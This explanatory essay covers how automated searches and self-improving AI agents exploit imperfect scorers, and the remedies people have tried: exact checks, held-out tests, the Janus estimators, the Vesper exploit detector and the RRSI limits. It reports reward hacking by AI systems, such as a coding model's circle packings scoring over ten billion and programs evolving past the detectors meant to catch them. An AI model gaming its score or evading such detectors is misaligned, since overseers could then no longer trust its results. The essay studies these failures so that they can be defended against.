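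Much like *Hyperagents*, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey lists the quality of feedback and independent checking among the main constraints. Both problems date back at least to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

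## How can a score be kept tied to the goal during a long search?

EURISKO relied on a person to check each variant, but a search that makes thousands of them can't, so most remedies have to work automatically. The strongest remedy is a scorer that makes no mistakes, but few goals allow one, while weaker remedies apply to more goals.

### Exact checks

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker is correct, it rejects every invalid proof, however long the search runs. Stronger selection then does no harm, because no invalid proof gets a high score.

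A search that works with approximate numbers can get a similar guarantee if its final result is checked with exact arithmetic. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) looked for a better upper bound on the exponent for multiplying very large matrices. An earlier theorem shows that any values that satisfy certain constraints give a valid bound. The search adjusted about 7 million values in ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds, and the researchers then certified the final bound with exact fractions. One quantity in the constraints has no exact formula, so they used an upper limit for it. If that limit is too high, the bound is weaker but still valid. In AlphaEvolve's integration problem, by contrast, the scorer's errors could raise a score.

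The new bound was 2.371177, down from 2.371339. About 60% of the improvement came from the researchers' own optimisation method and the rest from AlphaEvolve's changes to it. OpenAI has since obtained a lower exponent, 9/4, but the 2.371177 bound is still true.

A proof guarantees only the statement that someone wrote down. GenProg's "repair" of a sorting program, which made it return an empty list, could be formally proved to produce sorted output. Writing the right statement can take most of the effort. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, and the most time-consuming part was redesigning the score and the set-up until they matched the mathematical goal.

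Exact checking also needs a goal that a program can check. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that a reliable verifier gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but that only some fields, such as algorithms and proofs, have one.

Without a proof, a designer can check the winner with a second scorer, preferably one that someone else wrote from a description of the goal. Oved and colleagues exposed the 3-of-300 schedule by counting the transactions. A second scorer is little help if it has the same gap as the first or accepts data that the design supplies. By the time it is run, the search may also have used most of its budget on copies of an exploit.

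### Evidence the search has not used

Held-out tests, which the search never uses for selection, can reveal that a design won by luck or by memorising the cases used in the search. If the designer uses them to choose between runs, they become another validation set and lose this value. They also fail to detect designs that exploit a gap they share with the original scorer.

Changing the tests during the search makes memorising them useless. But a design can still exploit whatever all the tests have in common, or it may pass a random test by chance, as Ofria's organisms did.

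Sometimes the true test takes too long to run on every design. If each test takes 10 hours, testing 1,000 designs one after another takes almost 14 months. A designer can instead train a fast estimator on a few true results, use it to score designs during the search, and run occasional true tests to correct it. The computer scientist Yaochu Jin calls this mix of estimates and true tests "evolution control". The designer may run the true test on a few designs in each generation, or on every design in some generations and none in the others.

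In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator on variants close to the natural form of green fluorescent protein, then let a search follow its estimates without the correction. As selection moved the search away from the training examples, the estimated score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

### Updating the scorer

Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, evolves the estimators as well as the programs they judge. A language model writes both. An estimator is a short program that may contain equations from the field, with adjustable numbers that Janus fits to true results. The main steps are:

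1. The language model writes new programs, using as parents only programs that have passed the true test.
2. Several estimators score each new program, and Janus puts it in a waiting list.
3. Janus periodically sends a program from the list to the true test. If the result is valid, the program can become a parent. The estimates no longer count.
4. The result goes into an archive, and the estimators that recommended the program gain or lose credit for programs of that kind.
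5. After a batch of results, Janus refits the estimators. The language model also writes new ones, and Janus favours those whose top choices include the best programs in the archive.

To choose a program for the true test, Janus calculates

priority = a × p × s + b × p × u + c × d,

where s is the program's estimated quality, p its estimated chance of being valid, u the uncertainty of the estimate and d the difference between its code and existing programs. The weights a, b and c are fixed. The second and third terms send some true tests to places where the estimators may be wrong.

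Liu and colleagues compared Janus with an ordinary search that used the true test on every program. They counted how many true tests each needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement.

| Task | Ordinary search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a computer network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
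| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59%, although Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per true test. The extra tokens are worth using when a test takes hours. Checking AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method takes less than a thousandth of a second, while a realistic simulation of a large data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours.

Updating the estimators seems to improve the results. On the light task, the final improvement over the starting program fell from 656% to 430% when Liu and colleagues stopped the estimators from evolving. It fell to 405% when they selected estimators by how well they ranked the whole archive instead of how well they found the best programs. These figures are rough, since each comes from three runs and the full system's results varied widely. With a weaker language model, Janus was behind the ordinary search for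 much of the battery task but finished ahead.

These experiments measure how much testing Janus saves, not how well it prevents exploits. The ordinary search did not rely on an estimator, so it could not exploit an estimator's errors. Janus's protection probably comes mainly from its rule that only programs that have taken the true test can become parents, and none of the reported comparisons removes that rule. The "true" tests in the five tasks are also simulations. The battery test, for example, predicts a battery's lifetime from its early wear, so a charging plan that exploited an error in that prediction could still become a parent.

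### Keeping suspects out of the next generation

A search can also check for exploits as it goes. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) present Vesper, which uses coding agents to evolve programs. After the scorer rates a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper doesn't use suspected exploits as parents for new programs.

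The test was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version twice with the same token budget. Without the detector, the stronger model's best score was over ten billion, while the best known packings score about 2.636. The table gives the best scores, excluding any above 3 from the runs without a detector.

| Model | With detector | Without detector | Share of programs flagged |
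|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, able to read past attempts | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, able to read past attempts | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the detector helped the stronger model, but in their figures it never raised the best genuine score. It also used tokens that could have gone toward generating more programs. In the first row, the search produced 338 programs with the detector and 452 without it. Perhaps the exploits did little lasting damage because Vesper chose 30% of parents from the lower-scoring programs, which kept some genuine designs in use.

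A crude filter worked here because a score of ten billion is obviously false. A detector that reads the code may be more useful against exploits that raise the score only slightly, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Only the stronger model produced programs that the detector flagged. This fits the researchers' view that more capable models need more checking, but the comparison covers only two models on one task. The flagged share may also include false alarms and omit exploits that the detector missed.

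### Why a detector becomes part of the score

Once a detector decides which designs can be parents, the search selects on a new score. A design x keeps its old score M(x) if it passes the detector and is rejected otherwise. The design with the highest new score may be a good one or an exploit that the detector misses.

Suppose 40 of 500 designs are exploits and the detector catches 95% of them. If the two it misses have the highest scores, they will produce the most offspring. Those offspring inherit both the exploit and whatever made the detector miss it, so the detector will probably catch fewer than 95% of exploits in the next generation. Ofria's organisms evolved to evade his test in this way.

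Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, includes safety and correctness checks in the score. A program that fails a basic safety check gets a score such as −10,000, and failed correctness checks are also penalized. But the guide recommends partial credit where possible, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Partial credit guides the search, but it also rewards any change that satisfies one more check, even if the program is no more correct.

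A designer can therefore use one detector for selection and keep another only for measurement. The second stays more informative because no design has gained offspring by passing it. If the second detector finds an exploit, the designer can stop the run and repair the scorer. Restarting until it finds nothing also selects for passing it, but among a few runs instead of thousands of designs. Hiding the detector helps less if the designs can alter the records it reads, as they could in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

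### Limiting the search

Instead of improving the scorer, a designer can limit how closely the search fits it. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply this idea to agents that improve their own instructions, tools and other code while the language model stays fixed. Their method, regularised recursive self-improvement, allows changes to any part of that code but limits how many changes a new version can combine. In round t of T, the limit is

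b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)).

If b_max is 5 and b_min is 1, a version can combine five changes at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Having fewer changes in each version makes it easier to tell which one helped. The system records every attempt so that it doesn't keep testing ideas that have failed. When progress stalls, it reserves some of the allowed changes for parts of the code it hasn't yet tried to change.

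Other rules decide which versions survive. Before scoring, a critic rejects changes that contain task names, answers or other material specific to the benchmark. Xia and colleagues also test the original agent repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance, which they call δ. A new version must score no more than δ below the best score so far, so a series of small losses can't add up. If it scores more than δ above the current version, its extra cost must satisfy

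ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are fixed. The system also marks parts of the code for deletion if they have stopped producing gains.

In one experiment, Xia and colleagues evolved agents on legal tasks, then tested them unchanged on held-out tasks from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

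| Version | Selection tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average on other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All limits | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without limits, the agent gained 3.4 points on the selection tasks and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. With all the limits, it gained 1.1 points on the selection tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. A designer who looked only at the selection score would have wrongly chosen the version without limits. The held-out legal tasks would not have helped much with the choice, because all the evolved versions scored within half a point of one another on them. Two of four earlier methods tested in the same way left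 the agent worse on the other benchmarks than before it evolved. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites two further studies in which agents tuned on one set of tasks improved only partly on others.

Language models grade the legal tasks and at least two of the other benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from writing in a style that such graders score higher. But the method also improved engineering designs, which simulators grade by fixed rules, by 4.9 points on the selection tasks and 4.3 on a different benchmark. The corresponding gains in coding were 6.0 and 1.8 points.

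The limits on change, length and running time apply to exploits and real improvements alike. A program that returns an empty list is shorter and faster than any real sorting program, so it would meet the limits on length and running time more easily. Such limits work best against exploits that need a lot of special code, such as a stored list of answers. The critic can catch other exploits, but it is a detector inside the loop, so it has the weakness already described.

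Milder selection gives rare exploits less chance to take over, but it doesn't help identify them, and selection milder than the critical strength slows real progress. Keeping a varied archive of programs doesn't identify exploits either, but it makes them easier to recover from. If a designer finds that the leading family of programs is exploiting the score, the archive may still contain genuine programs from which to continue.

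### Does every repair invite another exploit?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that selection on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. The paper discusses the "proxy treadmill", a term McCoy and Haig introduced in 2020. Those under selection find an easier way to produce the signal they are selected on, those selecting demand more of it or add another requirement, and the cycle repeats. John and colleagues expect such a system to remain unstable, with signals that grow larger and more elaborate.

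In pregnant primates and horses, for example, the mother's body originally used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that imitates it. Over what were apparently several rounds of this contest, embryos came to produce enormous amounts of the imitation, and mothers came to require that much. Mutations also changed the imitation's structure so that it lasts longer in the blood.

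Some searches still find exploits after the score is repaired. Krcah's second jumping score produced creatures that fell over instead of jumping, and image classifiers could still be fooled by new images after many rounds of retraining. If every scorer worked like this, repairs would only postpone the next exploit.

Other repairs seem to have ended the problem. The alternating networks disappeared once the researchers randomised the order of food and poison. Ofria's third repair worked after two had failed, and the researchers on the algebraic geometry project eventually found a score that matched their goal. Georgiev and colleagues successfully used a restriction to step functions on problems related to the integration one.

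Most of the repairs that lasted removed what a whole family of exploits depended on. With a random order, no network can succeed by any form of counting. Retraining a classifier on fooling images, by contrast, only adds examples, and the number of possible images is practically unlimited. John and colleagues accept a similar exception in nature, where some signals can't be inflated because they are causally tied to the quality they indicate. An exact count of multiplications in a verified method is a signal of this kind, because the only way to lower it is to find a method that uses fewer.

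Search can keep finding new exploits after each repair to the score, but this does not always happen. The cycle is most likely to continue when the goal is broad, the score depends on how results look, and each repair covers only the latest exploit. Even a successful repair is hard to confirm, because researchers usually stop looking when they no longer see exploits, and a subtle one may remain.

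### When the scorer drifts too

Updating a scorer can create a different problem, in which the scorer and the population adapt to each other and move away from the goal together. The biologist Ronald Fisher described something similar in peacocks. If most peahens prefer long tails, a peahen that prefers short ones will have sons that few peahens choose. The preference and the tail can then reinforce each other even if a long tail no longer indicates a healthy male.

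In a designed search, the score can drift from the goal when the scorer learns from the population's own winners. Suppose a language model judges essays, and the designer retrains it each round on the essays it rated highest. If it slightly favours long essays, the next round's essays will be longer, and so will the examples it is retrained on. The essays will fit the judge's criteria more and more closely, but that is no evidence that they are good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this pattern in the training of language models, where models and their evaluators often come to share blind spots instead of removing them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, also warns that badly chosen feedback can let errors accumulate from round to round.

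The remedy is to correct the scorer with evidence that comes from outside both the scorer and the population. This evidence could be physical measurements, human judgements made without seeing the score, or results against a fixed panel of outside opponents, such as the human-written Core War programs. Janus corrects its scorer with the results of its true tests.

Even true results can give a biased picture if the estimators decide which programs to test. When an estimator recommends a bad program, the true test exposes the mistake and the estimator loses credit. But when all the estimators reject a good program, it never reaches the true test, so the mistake goes unrecorded and can't be used to improve the next estimators. Janus therefore sends some new programs to the true test without ranking them first. Each of these tests uses a lot of resources on a program that may well be poor, but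 without them the estimators could all keep rejecting the same kinds of good program for the whole search.
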